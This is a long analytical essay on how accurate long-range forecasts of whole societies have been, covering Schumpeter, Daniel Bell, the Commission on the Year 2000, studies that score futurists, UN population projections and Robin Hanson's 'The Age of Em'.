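Schumpeter's forecast that entrepreneurs would die out looked good for a generation and then much worse. According to the National Science Foundation's surveys, firms with more than 25,000 employees carried out about 70 per cent of American industrial research in 1981, but only about 40 per cent in 1999. The five most valuable American companies in 2025 were Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet and Amazon, all founded by entrepreneurs after 1970. Schumpeter was right that lenders and customers had become more willing to accept new things, but he drew the wrong conclusion,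 because less resistance to novelty allows more people to succeed as entrepreneurs.

Some evidence supports Schumpeter. Specialists in large organisations develop airliners and run drug trials much as he described. New firms have also become less common in the United States, where the share of firms less than a year old fell from about one in eight around 1980 to about one in twelve in the 2010s.

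Small owners dwindled as Schumpeter expected. Nearly a fifth of American workers were self-employed in the late 1940s, but only about a tenth were in the 2010s, even counting those who had incorporated their businesses. The aristocracy lost its remaining political power. But business did not become defenceless when these protecting groups decayed, and this is the link in his argument that fails most clearly. He wrote that nobody in England was still "rich after taxes", and that American business had put up no real resistance to crushing taxation. The top American income tax rate then fell from 91 per cent for most of the 1950s to 28 per cent in 1988. Union members fell from about a third of American employees in the mid-1950s to about a tenth in 2025.

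The evidence on intellectuals is mixed. Higher education grew enormously, and the New York Federal Reserve finds that around four in ten recent American graduates work in jobs that do not require a degree. But graduates as a group are still less likely to be unemployed than other workers. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 54 per cent of Americans viewed capitalism favourably and 39 per cent viewed socialism favourably, so hostility to capitalism is common but far from the "almost universal" level Schumpeter saw in his own day.

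He also overlooked intellectuals who might defend capitalism. In his last lecture he joked about a mountain in Switzerland where economists met to condemn state intervention, and observed that nobody bothered to attack them. He almost certainly meant the Mont Pelerin Society, which Friedrich Hayek had founded two years earlier. Its members' ideas later influenced Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan. Schumpeter was right that writers with no practical responsibility could change policy, but he wrongly expected them to be capitalism's critics.

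Families did shrink, but only after the baby boom had made them larger for twenty years. In the mid-2020s, American women were having about 1.6 children on average. Businessmen have still gone on founding and expanding companies, so either they have other motives or the family motive requires fewer children than Schumpeter supposed.

Schumpeter defined socialism by who controls production, and by that measure his forecast of socialism was wrong. American government bodies produce only about an eighth of national output, slightly less than in 1970. Total government spending is a poorer measure, because much of it goes on pensions and benefits, which people then spend in private shops. That spending rose in the United States from about a fifth of output in the late 1930s to about 36 per cent in the mid-2020s, and in Britain it reached about 45 per cent.

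He came closer with what he called "laborist" capitalism. In 1949 he listed policies that even opponents of socialism now took for granted, including measures against recessions, redistributive taxes, social security and free public services. This describes most rich countries today well. He doubted that such a system could last, because heavy regulation might stifle the growth that paid for it, but it has lasted more than 75 years. His century runs until 2042, and governments have recently taken full or partial ownership of some firms. Britain began returning passenger train operators to public ownership in 2025, and the American government bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. These changes are small compared with the privatizations of the 1980s.

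### Bell's post-industrial society

Thirty years after Schumpeter, Bell (1973) made a less dramatic argument in *The coming of post-industrial society* and did not expect any class to overthrow another. Mills (2024), in *The Arrival of Post-Industrial Society*, divides Bell's thesis into four parts. Most people would work in services rather than in farming or manufacturing. Scientific knowledge would become the main source of new products and growth, as it already was in chemicals, electronics and nuclear power. Experts would therefore become essential to planning and policy, and a professional and technical class would gain standing.

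Bell differed from Marx, and in part from Schumpeter, in separating the economy from politics and culture. He thought the United States and the Soviet Union were both becoming post-industrial while their politics stayed far apart. He also hedged much as Schumpeter had, saying there was "no guarantee" that a society's tendencies would reach their logical limits.

Reviewers disagreed about whether Bell had shown anything. Coser's *The Politics of the Future* (1974) found the book disappointing and its main thesis unproven. When the book was reissued in 1999, the Los Angeles Times' *Why Daniel Bell Keeps Getting It Right* judged that it had become more timely, and said that little of this had been obvious in 1973.

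### The employment claims

Much of Bell's forecast about jobs was already obvious when he made it. By 1970 service industries provided about 69 per cent of American jobs outside farming, so the United States already met his first test of a post-industrial society. The share rose to 81 per cent in 2000 and about 86 per cent in 2025. Manufacturing's share fell from 25 per cent to 13 and then to 8 over the same period, although factories produced more than twice as much in 2025 as in 1970. That fits Bell's view that industry would lose its central place without disappearing.

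The next table shows what kind of work people did. The figures are rounded from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, which changed its occupational categories more than once, so small differences mean little.

| Share of employed Americans | 1970 | 2000 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical workers | 14% | 19% | about 25% |
| Managers | 11% | 15% | about 19% |
| Service workers, such as cooks, cleaners and carers | 12% | 14% | about 17% |
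| Manual workers outside farming | 35% | 25% | about 21% |

Bell was right about professional and technical workers, who grew from one worker in seven to one in four. But their share had been rising since at least 1900, when it was about 4 per cent. A straight line from 1900 to 1970, continued to 2000, gives

$$14 + 30 \times \frac{14 - 4}{70} \approx 18$$

or 18 per cent, within a point of the actual figure. Continued to 2025, the line gives 22 per cent, which is a little low. Bell's theory therefore got the direction right, as a ruler would have done.

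Bell added more by forecasting which services would grow. In a passage written after the term "post-industrial society" had become common, he named health and education as the main areas of expansion. New Learning Online's *Daniel Bell on the Post-Industrial Society* reproduces the passage. Private health and education services provided about 6 per cent of American jobs outside farming in 1970 and about 17 per cent in 2025.

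Bell's comparison with the Soviet Union turned out badly. In the late 1980s only a little over two-fifths of Soviet workers were in services, so the country never met his first test before it broke up.

### Experts and politicians

Bell's claim about the growing importance of scientific knowledge has also proved fairly accurate. American spending on research and development rose from about 2.5 per cent of output in 1970 to about 3.5 per cent in the early 2020s. But he also expected this growth to shift power away from corporations. He wrote in Daedalus that innovation was moving from industrial corporations to universities and research organisations, and he titled a chapter of his 1973 book "The Subordination of the Corporation". Research funding instead shifted towards business. The federal government paid for more than half of American research in 1970, but by the early 2020s business paid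 for about three-quarters of it.

Whether Bell was right about planning depends on what he meant by it. Critics have accused him of mistaking a post-war fashion for a permanent change. Mills replies that Bell expected governments to rely more on technical advice when they made policy, not to adopt central planning. Governments do now rely on it more. Regulators weigh costs against benefits, and scientists advise on research budgets. Probably the best example, which Mills does not use, is that many governments have handed control of interest rates to economists at independent central banks.

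This defence is sound but incomplete. According to *Predicting the Future of American Society*, Bell also thought that forecasting could coordinate American society and take the place of a planning system. In 1972 Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment to study the effects of new technologies, which was close to what he had in mind, but it stopped funding the office in 1995. A 1975 bill for national economic planning never passed. Governments consult experts constantly, but they did not build the forecasting institutions that Bell thought a complex society would need.

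Bell predicted that politicians, not experts, would keep the power to say yes or no, but that people would resent experts and graduates anyway. Mills finds this part of the book uncannily prescient, and it is the best of Bell's political forecasts. Education has become one of the main dividing lines in American elections. In the 2024 exit polls, 55 per cent of graduates voted for Kamala Harris and 56 per cent of non-graduates for Donald Trump. Bell's examples of this resentment came from the left, such as community councils that wanted authority over doctors, whereas the strongest attacks on experts have since come from the right. He was also writing just after the student protests of the late 1960s, so he had already seen the revolt against experts begin.

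Bell did not foresee Thatcher and Reagan. The sociologist Paul Starr criticizes him for expecting the social-democratic mood of the post-war decades to continue. Mills answers that Bell's theory allows for any kind of politics, since it separates politics from the economy. That saves the theory, but if a post-industrial society can be liberal, conservative or Soviet, a forecaster who knows that one is coming can say almost nothing about how it will be governed.

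### The Commission on the Year 2000

Bell worked out many of these ideas as chairman of the Commission on the Year 2000, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences started in 1964. The Commission had more than thirty members, including Kahn, Iklé and the economist Wassily Leontief, and over fifty other scholars took part (Rodriguez 2015, *Commission on the Year 2000*, an exhibit from the Academy's archives). The Carnegie Corporation and the Corning Glass Works Foundation funded the Commission. It adopted methods from RAND, including scenarios and *Delphi*, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

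The Commission wanted to anticipate problems early enough to choose between solutions, and its members did not try to agree on a forecast. Newspapers nevertheless reported that it foresaw disposable paper clothing, bills paid by home computer and up to 218 days off a year. The last figure matches Kahn and Wiener's leisure scenario, in which people work 147 days a year and have the other 218 off.

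Bell expected a national computer system by 2000, with "tens of thousands" of terminals in homes and offices connected to giant central computers. People would use the terminals to look things up, order goods and pay bills. *Robert Fulford's column about Daniel Bell's Toward the Year 2000* credits him with predicting the internet and says he got only the scale wrong and should have written "tens of millions". More than 40 million American households were online in 2000, so Bell's figure was too low by a factor of about a thousand. The scale mattered because he concluded that computers would change intellectual life and organisations more than daily life, which would have been reasonable for a network of 40,000 terminals.

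Bell and Stephen Graubard, the editor of Daedalus, wrote a new preface for a 1997 edition of the Commission's papers, reviewing its foresight and "one startling failure". Time's *Can The Millennium Deliver?* reports that Bell conceded the forecasters had left out the dramatic change in the role of women. Mead's paper did deal with that change, though the other members did not take it up, so Time overstates the omission when it says there was no reference to it at all. Nobody listed the Commission's claims and counted how many had come true.

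Time also got the Commission's economic record backwards. It says that the forecasters expected national output to reach $3.6 trillion and fell about $5 trillion short of the real figure. Kahn and Wiener made their estimates in 1965 dollars, and prices had risen about fourfold since then. If the $3.6 trillion was in 1965 dollars too, the comparable result is

$$\frac{8.6}{4} \approx 2.2 \text{ trillion dollars}$$

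and the forecast was more than 60 per cent too high.

More fundamentally, the critic Marcus Raskin complained that Bell and his colleagues assumed their own outlook would become the ruling one, and that people like them would share power with business and the military. This reading is unkind, and Bell's remarks about politicians keeping the final say count against it. But professors did forecast that universities would become the "gatekeepers" of society, which was right, and that policy would need more experts, which was too hopeful.

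### Long trends, short trends and theory

Both men reasoned from trends as well as theory, but their trends differed greatly in length.

| Claim | Evidence available at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bell: more service and professional jobs | Rising since at least 1900 | Right |
| Schumpeter: fewer small owners | Decades of decline | Right |
| Schumpeter: large firms make innovation routine | A few decades of company laboratories | Right for a generation, then partly reversed |
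| Bell: resentment of experts and graduates | A few years of protest | Right, though mostly from the other side of politics |
| Bell: planning by experts grows, corporations lose power | About 25 years of post-war growth in government | Mostly wrong |
| Schumpeter: business stops defending itself | The New Deal and wartime taxes | Wrong after 1980 |
| Schumpeter: socialism replaces capitalism | Theory, later supported by a few years of nationalisation | Wrong so far |

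The forecasts based on the longest trends were the most accurate, and those that inferred a shift in power from a change in the economy were the least accurate. Schumpeter usually went wrong in the inference. He saw correctly that owners were becoming shareholders, but he had no comparable evidence for his conclusion that shareholders would not defend their property. Bell's theory of resentment is the exception, because it was right even though he had little data for it.

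Forecasters can also miss a long trend because they don't look at it. About 34 per cent of American women had a job or were looking for one in 1950, and 43 per cent in 1970. A straight line through those two figures reaches 57 per cent in 2000, close to the actual 60. Bell had the numbers when he published in 1973, but his theory left out women's work, and he added it only in later editions.

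## How accurate long-range forecasts have been in larger samples

Several researchers have collected hundreds of long-range forecasts and counted how many came true. The success rates they found for well-known futurists range from 3 to nearly 50 per cent, and much of the variation comes from how the researchers counted.

### A hit rate of about a third

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covered the widest range of subjects. It took 761 checkable forecasts from 16 reports, all looking at least ten years ahead. The reports include *The Year 2000*, *The Limits to Growth*, a 1964 RAND survey of experts and several United Nations studies. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the stated date. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

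The team could determine the outcomes of 435 of the forecasts, of which 152 (35 per cent) succeeded. Kahn and Wiener's book had 12 successes out of 32, close to the average. Nobody knows whether the forecasts the team could not check would have done better or worse.

The 35 per cent figure is rough because the study scored every forecast on its timing. This counted some nearly correct forecasts as failures, such as the one about Canadian women's employment. Muehlhauser points out that it also scored others too generously. A forecast that the world would have fewer than seven billion people in 2000 does not predict the timing of an event, yet forecasts like it could receive a timing error of zero. He advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

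### Why the counts disagree

In 2022 Arb Research, a small firm, scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the work and chose the three because they were famous for their stories rather than for the accuracy of their predictions. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions about technology and its effects. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The last two columns show how much the results depend on the ambiguous cases, which Arb left out of its hit rate.

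| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | If ambiguous counts as wrong | If ambiguous counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, called the results mediocre but far from hopeless. Asimov impressed him most. In 1964, Asimov wrote that people in 2014 would use telephone screens to study documents and photographs. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky admits he has no numerical standard for "fine". He also had a stake in the answer, since he was defending his own claims about the long-run future against readers who thought them hopeless.

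The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and rated Patrick Dixon's predictions 10 per cent accurate, Ray Kurzweil's 7 per cent and Michio Kaku's 3 per cent. Five others had made predictions too vague, too distant or too few to score. For comparison, he added people he remembered as good predictors, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50 per cent. He concedes that picking them from memory introduces bias.

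Scorers have differed widely on the predictions of Kurzweil, an inventor who expects technology to improve at an ever faster rate. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, citing a Wikipedia list, credited him with 127 correct or nearly correct predictions out of 147, or 86 per cent. Luu marked the predictions on that list and arrived at 7 per cent, so the gap must come mostly from how the two men marked them.

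Arb and Luu also selected different kinds of claims. Arb collected casual remarks from a whole body of writing, including some safe predictions, such as Heinlein's that nobody would travel through time. Luu's futurists had become famous for predicting, which favours bold claims.

Arb and Luu also handled vagueness differently. Arb set aside individual ambiguous predictions, while Luu gave no percentage to writers who were vague most of the time. Some admirers of the designer Buckminster Fuller are far more generous, saying that he foresaw Bitcoin because he once described a future accounting system in which wealth was really energy. Luu checked the interview where Fuller described this system and found that Bitcoin doesn't come close to fitting the rest of the description.

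Arb scored only outcomes, whereas Luu wanted to know which ways of reasoning deserve trust. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the human life span was growing by almost half a year every year, and would be growing by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu found that life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Scoring by outcomes would count this as one miss, but Luu sees a habit of rounding figures up to fit a theory, which is a reason to distrust Kurzweil's other forecasts as well. Luu's approach is more useful for deciding whether to believe a new forecast, but it relies more on personal judgment.

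Scorers can disagree even about the same text. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer asked language models to repeat part of Arb's work on a newspaper article by Asimov. One model found between 6 and 17 predictions, depending on the run. After Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer together, a representative run with a steadier model produced ten predictions that matched Arb's, seven of them with the same score. Ten is a tiny sample, but it suggests that a difference of a few percentage points between two futurists' accuracy scores is meaningless.

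### Accuracy and distance

Mullins reported that how far ahead a forecast was made had no effect on its accuracy. Forecasts succeeded 34 per cent of the time at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent beyond that. But her rule allows larger errors for more distant forecasts. A ten-year forecast can be off by three years and still count as successful, while a 33-year forecast can be off by ten. Her appendix calculates how often a random guess would succeed at each distance, but her main test compared every forecast with a single average of 21 per cent.

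| Forecast period | Random guess succeeds | Forecasts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 12% | 34% |
| 20 years | 22% | 33% (11 to 20 years) |
| 33 years | 35% | 36% (all over 20 years) |

Ten-year forecasts easily beat random guessing, but 33-year forecasts do not stand out from it in this sample. Muehlhauser is not convinced by the random-guess model, since it too assumes that every claim is about timing. Even so, these figures give little support to the idea that accuracy holds up over decades. Kurzweil's predictions were also less accurate further ahead. Karnofsky cites two projects that scored predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of those for 2009 were true as false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one.

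How fast accuracy declines depends on the subject. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

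Their follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures how well forecasters ranked the risks. The score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that did not, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
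| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | about 0.75 |

The forecasts ranked the countries well, and their probabilities were also good. On average, specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 71 to 75 per cent chance of going nuclear within 25 years, and all three did. They gave Iran 52 per cent, Iraq 37, and Japan, Germany and most others 6 or less. Across the 23 countries, the specialists' averages had a Brier score of about 0.03, better than the generalists' 0.05 or 0.06. Someone who said that no country would go nuclear would have scored 3/23, or 0.13. Averaging makes both groups look more accurate than their individual members because individual errors cancel, but both groups' averages clearly beat a forecast of "no change" over the 25 years.

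Tetlock and colleagues chose borders and nuclear arsenals because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Some of the questions were easy, since India had already tested a nuclear device in 1974. The samples were small, and the forecasters had little time to think. The specialists' advantage may also partly reflect luck, since it might have vanished if Iran had built a bomb and its neighbours had followed.

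The political scientist Daniel Treisman, whose comments Tetlock and colleagues discuss, suggests that specialists help most when events follow regular causes that outsiders don't know. For example, a specialist can check whether a country has the materials, skills and motives it needs to build a nuclear bomb. But borders change for so many local reasons that no one can master them all.

Very few forecasts that look more than 25 years ahead can be scored yet. Tetlock also asked in 1997 about the risk of nuclear war over the next 50 and 100 years, and the last of those answers can't be scored until 2097. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer tournament on threats to humanity as a whole. Specialists were more pessimistic than generalists with good forecasting records. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's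 forecasts, and only events can show which group is better calibrated.

### Technology is easier than its effects

In Mullins's sample, the subject mattered more clearly than the distance:

| Subject | Forecasts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 18% |

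Only the low figure for the economy stands out statistically. It may be low partly because more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did badly in general.

Arb's scorers separated predictions about what a technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Comparing the two groups matters more for descriptions of whole societies. Subtracting the first group from the total gives the hit rate for the second.

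| | What technology can do | Its economic and cultural effects |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) |
| Clarke | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) |
| Heinlein | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) |

All three writers did worse at predicting the social effects of inventions. The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, and the predictions may have differed in difficulty. But *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay based on wide reading rather than a count, also suggests that futurists have been fairly good at judging what would become feasible and poor at foreseeing long-term social consequences. Iklé would also have expected this, since the social effects of an invention depend on what people come to want.

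### Trend lines, models and experts

Simple extrapolation did best in Mullins's results. Forecasts from numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those from less formal trend analysis, 38 per cent for models, 30 per cent for scenarios and 16 per cent for expert opinion.

After her team removed extreme misses, the experts scored 17 per cent, below the 21 per cent for a random guess, yet her summary says that every method beat guessing. The statistical test assumed that a method was at least as good as guessing unless the data refuted this. The 58 expert forecasts were too few to refute it, and the summary treats this as proof of skill.

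The ranking of methods is also shaky, because all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND survey and all the informal trend forecasts came from one NASA report. Comparing the methods therefore partly means comparing two documents on different subjects.

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, ran a cleaner test over a much shorter period. It gave teams of social scientists 39 months of American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and asked for monthly forecasts for the year from May 2020. The 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts. A second tournament six months later had 120 teams and 546 forecasts. The scoring rule allows comparison between measures that vary by different amounts:

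$$\text{scaled error} = \frac{\text{average error of the forecast}}{\text{average monthly change in the earlier data}}$$

The organisers compared the scientists with three simple rules: the historical average, a straight trend line, and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes drawn from the past. The scientists beat all three rules on only one of 12 measures in the first tournament and on five in the second. On polarisation in the second tournament, the trend line's error was about half the scientists' error. Overall, the scientists did no better than 802 members of the public who saw the same data, although they were more accurate on four measures.

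The year was unusual because the pandemic had just begun, and one-year results don't show how well theory can predict over thirty years. Treisman has found that the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to predict over the long run than the short, because temporary disturbances even out. Still, the teams that did best had studied the subject, used simple models and started from past data. Luu likewise says his accurate predictors knew one field deeply and made a habit of learning from their mistakes. Expertise seems to help forecasters much more when they start from the trend than when they use expertise in place of it.

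### World population in 2000

Demographers have the best long-range record of anyone who forecasts whole societies. The table shows the United Nations' medium projections of world population for 2000, when the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The last column gives a naive baseline that continues the growth rate of the previous decade (or of the years since 1950, for the first row), using modern estimates of past population.

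| Year of projection | Projected for 2000 | Error | Naive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 6.3 billion | 3% too high | 6.4 billion |
| 1963 | 6.1 billion | under 1% | 6.5 billion |
| 1968 | 6.5 billion | 6% too high | 6.7 billion |
| 1973 | 6.3 billion | 2% too high | 6.8 billion |

The projections were more accurate than the baseline every time, and the margin tended to grow, because the demographers expected birth rates to fall and the baseline included no such decline.

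They began with the number of people of each age. For each group aged *a*, they estimated the share *s* who would survive another five years:

$$P_{a+5}(t+5) = P_a(t) \times s_a$$

They then multiplied the number of women at each age by an expected birth rate to get the number of births, and repeated the calculation for the next five years. Most of the inputs change slowly. The women who will have children over the next fifteen years are already alive, and average fertility took about three decades to fall from five children per woman in the late 1960s to 2.7 in 2000.

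Half the people alive in 2000 were under about 26, so the common explanation for this success, that most of them had already been born when the projections were made, is true only of projections from the mid-1970s onwards. In 1957 roughly three-quarters of them had yet to be born, so the first projection relied much more on a good guess about births and deaths.

*Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a report by the American National Research Council, found that UN population projections for individual countries missed by about 5 per cent on average after five years and 17 per cent after thirty. Projections of the world total were more accurate because overestimates for some countries offset underestimates for others. Still, the UN's 1951 projection for 1980 was far too low. It projected between 3.0 and 3.6 billion people, and the actual number was 4.4 billion, partly because death rates in poor countries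 fell much faster than demographers expected.

British demographers of the 1930s had better data than the UN did in 1951 and made a larger mistake. By 1933 women in England and Wales were having only about 1.7 children on average, too few to replace their parents' generation. In 1935 the demographer Enid Charles calculated that if births and deaths both kept falling, the population would shrink from about 40 million to about 4.4 million in 2035. This was a projection, but she later republished her book on the subject as *The Menace of Under-population*. Keynes said in a 1937 lecture that the population would soon stop growing or start to fall, and that hardly any social or economic fact about the future was more certain.

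Instead, births recovered during the Second World War, and fertility reached almost three children per woman in 1964. England and Wales had nearly 62 million people in 2024. A forecast of no change from 40 million would also have been poor, but far more accurate than 4.4 million.

Charles's arithmetic was much like the UN's, but she applied it to a century. That is more than three generations, so an error in the birth rate compounds. If each generation is three-quarters the size of the last, a population falls to about 38 per cent of its original size in a hundred years. If each is half the size, it falls to 10 per cent:

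$$0.75^{100/30} \approx 0.38, \qquad 0.5^{100/30} \approx 0.10$$

The second figure would leave about 4 million of the original 40 million, close to her result. She could not tell from her data which of these paths Britain would follow, if either.

Fertility eventually fell below the level that alarmed her, to about 1.4 children per woman in 2024. The population was still growing that year because of immigration, which she had left out of her forecast.

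## What these errors imply for forecasts of AI societies

The most detailed recent forecast of a distant society is *The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016). It describes a world in which most workers are *ems*, short for brain emulations. To make an em, engineers would scan a human brain and run a model with the same connections on a fast computer. A good enough model would think, talk and work like the person scanned, and anyone with spare hardware could copy it along with its memories and skills. Hanson expects cheap ems perhaps within a century.

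Hanson assumes that ems (brain emulations) are cheap, then applies standard results from economics, physics and other sciences to topics ranging from wages to swearing. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and he chooses numbers because they are likely or keep the analysis simple. The result is a conditional forecast of a whole society, and he gives reasons for far more of it than Kahn and Wiener did for theirs.

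### Wages, hours, growth and cities

Hanson's central prediction is that wages fall close to the cost of running the computer. As he explained to Gizmodo, once factories can make em hardware quickly, the wage for a job must fall to

$$w = c + \frac{T}{n} + e$$

Here *c* is the cost of renting and running hardware for one em, *T* is the cost of training an em for the job, *n* is the number of trained copies, and *e* is any extra pay needed to get two productive ems to compete for the work. If training a lawyer costs $200,000 and a firm makes a million copies, training adds 20 cents per copy. Hanson puts almost all wages within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Ems would be poor but never hungry or ill, and they would spend their leisure in luxurious virtual worlds.

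Ems, or computer emulations of human brains, would not have much leisure. Hanson suggests they might work 12 hours of each day as they experience it. A typical em runs at a thousand times human speed, so its 24-hour day takes 86 seconds. Copies called "spurs" do most of the work. Each starts fresh at the beginning of a working day and retires or ends when the day is over.

Hanson gives two arguments that the em economy would double every few weeks, compared with about every 15 years now. In *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), he divides history into ages of foraging, farming and industry, and claims that growth became over a hundred times faster at each change. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to under two months. In a passage quoted in Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), he notes that machine shops and factories take about one to three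 months to produce as much machinery as they contain. If factories could make workers as well as machines, he argues, the whole economy could grow at about that pace.

Fast minds also need to live close together. A human takes about a tenth of a second to react, so an em running at a thousand times human speed takes a ten-thousandth. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so two such ems must be within 15 kilometres of each other to talk without noticing a delay. Hanson therefore expects a few dense, hot cities, with cooling pipes filling about half their volume. He expects that humans will be too slow to compete and will all have to retire, but he said in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that collectively they will be rich and get richer fast.

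### Hanson's reading of the record

Hanson draws encouragement from the older forecasts. He calls *The Year 2000* "particularly accurate" because it was right about population, 80 per cent of its computing and communication forecasts were correct, and so were 50 per cent of its forecasts about other technology. He cites Albright for these percentages, but the second is too high, since fewer than 40 per cent of the forecasts outside computing were judged correct. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts of income and working hours are closer to Hanson's subject, and they were less accurate than simple trend extrapolations.

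His other main example is John Watkins, an engineer who described the year 2000 in a 1900 article. Alexander judges only 8 of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw cameras that send pictures across the world, but he also expected strawberries as large as apples and an alphabet without C, X and Q. Alexander traces the alphabet mistake to an assumption that Hanson often makes too, that people will adopt whatever is most efficient.

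Hanson expects to do better partly because he thinks few people have seriously tried. In a reply to Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), he argued that pundits, academics and managers gain more from being impressive than from being accurate, and he proposed that people who disagree should bet. This may explain why so many forecasts are careless, but not why people who worked hard at the task, as Kahn's institute did for five years, also failed.

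In the same debate, Gardner and Tetlock reported that experts who apply one analytical tool to everything forecast worse than chance. The economist John Cochrane's reply offers a better defence of Hanson's method. He said such experts do have an advantage with conditional questions, such as what happens if a government raises a tax. He thought economists usually know the direction of such an effect but find its size much harder to estimate. By that standard, Hanson's claim that cheap copying would push wages down deserves far more confidence than his doubling time or his 12-hour day. However, nobody has any experience of ems, while Cochrane's examples were policy changes for ordinary people, with long experience behind them.

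### What an average can hide

Keynes was right about average income, but he could infer little from it about who would receive that income or how they would choose to live. Hanson's prediction that humans will be rich has the same weakness, because he says only that they will be rich collectively. Suppose that investments grow as fast as the economy, which doubles every month. An investment of $1,000 would be worth about $4 million after a year, but someone with nothing invested would gain nothing from this growth. The poorer half of American households owned about 2.5 per cent of household wealth in the mid-2020s. Once their wages disappeared, many of them would depend on what the owners of capital or the government gave them.

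Output can also grow faster than living standards because a larger share of it goes to replacing worn-out equipment. Friedman calculates that replacement took slightly less than 10 per cent of American output in 1929 and just under 16 per cent in 2013. Hanson expects em buildings and machines to have short lives, so the gap between output and living standards would probably be wider in the economy he describes.

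Hanson has a good answer to the charge that, like Keynes, he has misjudged how much people want to work. Keynes's forecast required most people to prefer leisure, whereas Hanson's requires only a few people who prefer work, since employers can make as many copies of them as they like. He expects most wages to go to copies of the thousand most productive humans, so the average person's preferences hardly matter. Competition would also leave these copies much less choice than Keynes's workers had.

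But competition that strong would also remove much of the human life that Hanson describes. He allows for about a thousand useful "tweaks" to em minds, possibly including some that suppress sexual desire. Alexander expects employers to go further and use ems that never want to think about anything except their task. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan expects firms to copy robot-like people in the first place, and calls talk of ems' love lives and religion "silly". If competition is weaker, ems may keep their human lives, but laws and customs could then also limit their working hours, as they do in Europe.

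### Twenty claims at 90 per cent

Kahn and Wiener's list showed how quickly confident claims can add up to a doubtful picture. If a forecaster makes twenty independent claims and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

or 12 per cent. Hanson makes hundreds of claims. Caplan guessed in Econlib (2016) that, compared with tenured professors of social science, Hanson would rank around the 20th percentile for accuracy and at least the 99th for number of forecasts.

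The calculation underestimates the chance that all twenty claims are right if they share a cause. Suppose they all depend on one premise that has a 92 per cent chance of being true. If the premise holds, each claim has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and if it fails, they are all false. Each claim still has about a 90 per cent chance of being right overall, but the chance that all twenty are right rises to 61 per cent.

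| How the twenty claims are linked | All right | All wrong | Average number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12% | almost 0% | 18 |
| One shared premise, plus some separate errors | 61% | 8% | 18 |
| All true or all false together | 90% | 10% | 18 |

Linked predictions are more likely than independent ones to all be right or all be wrong. Hanson's main predictions are linked because low wages, long hours and rapid growth all require that firms can copy workers freely and sell their labour in open markets. If governments limited copying, all three could fail together. His ideas about em swearing depend much less on the rest, and an error there would matter little.

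If ems arrive as Hanson assumes, he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations. This claim is modest but vague, because people can learn something useful from a forecast that is mostly wrong. A scorer would do better to test his five or six main predictions and ignore the rest.

### Fast growth and what might slow it

World3 matched the data well until about 2000, but any model with steady growth would have done so too. Hanson's theory is similarly hard to test. It predicts an enormous jump in growth late in this century but roughly normal growth until then, as would a theory with no jump, so ordinary growth in the meantime is not evidence for one over the other. His historical pattern also contains only two jumps, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry.

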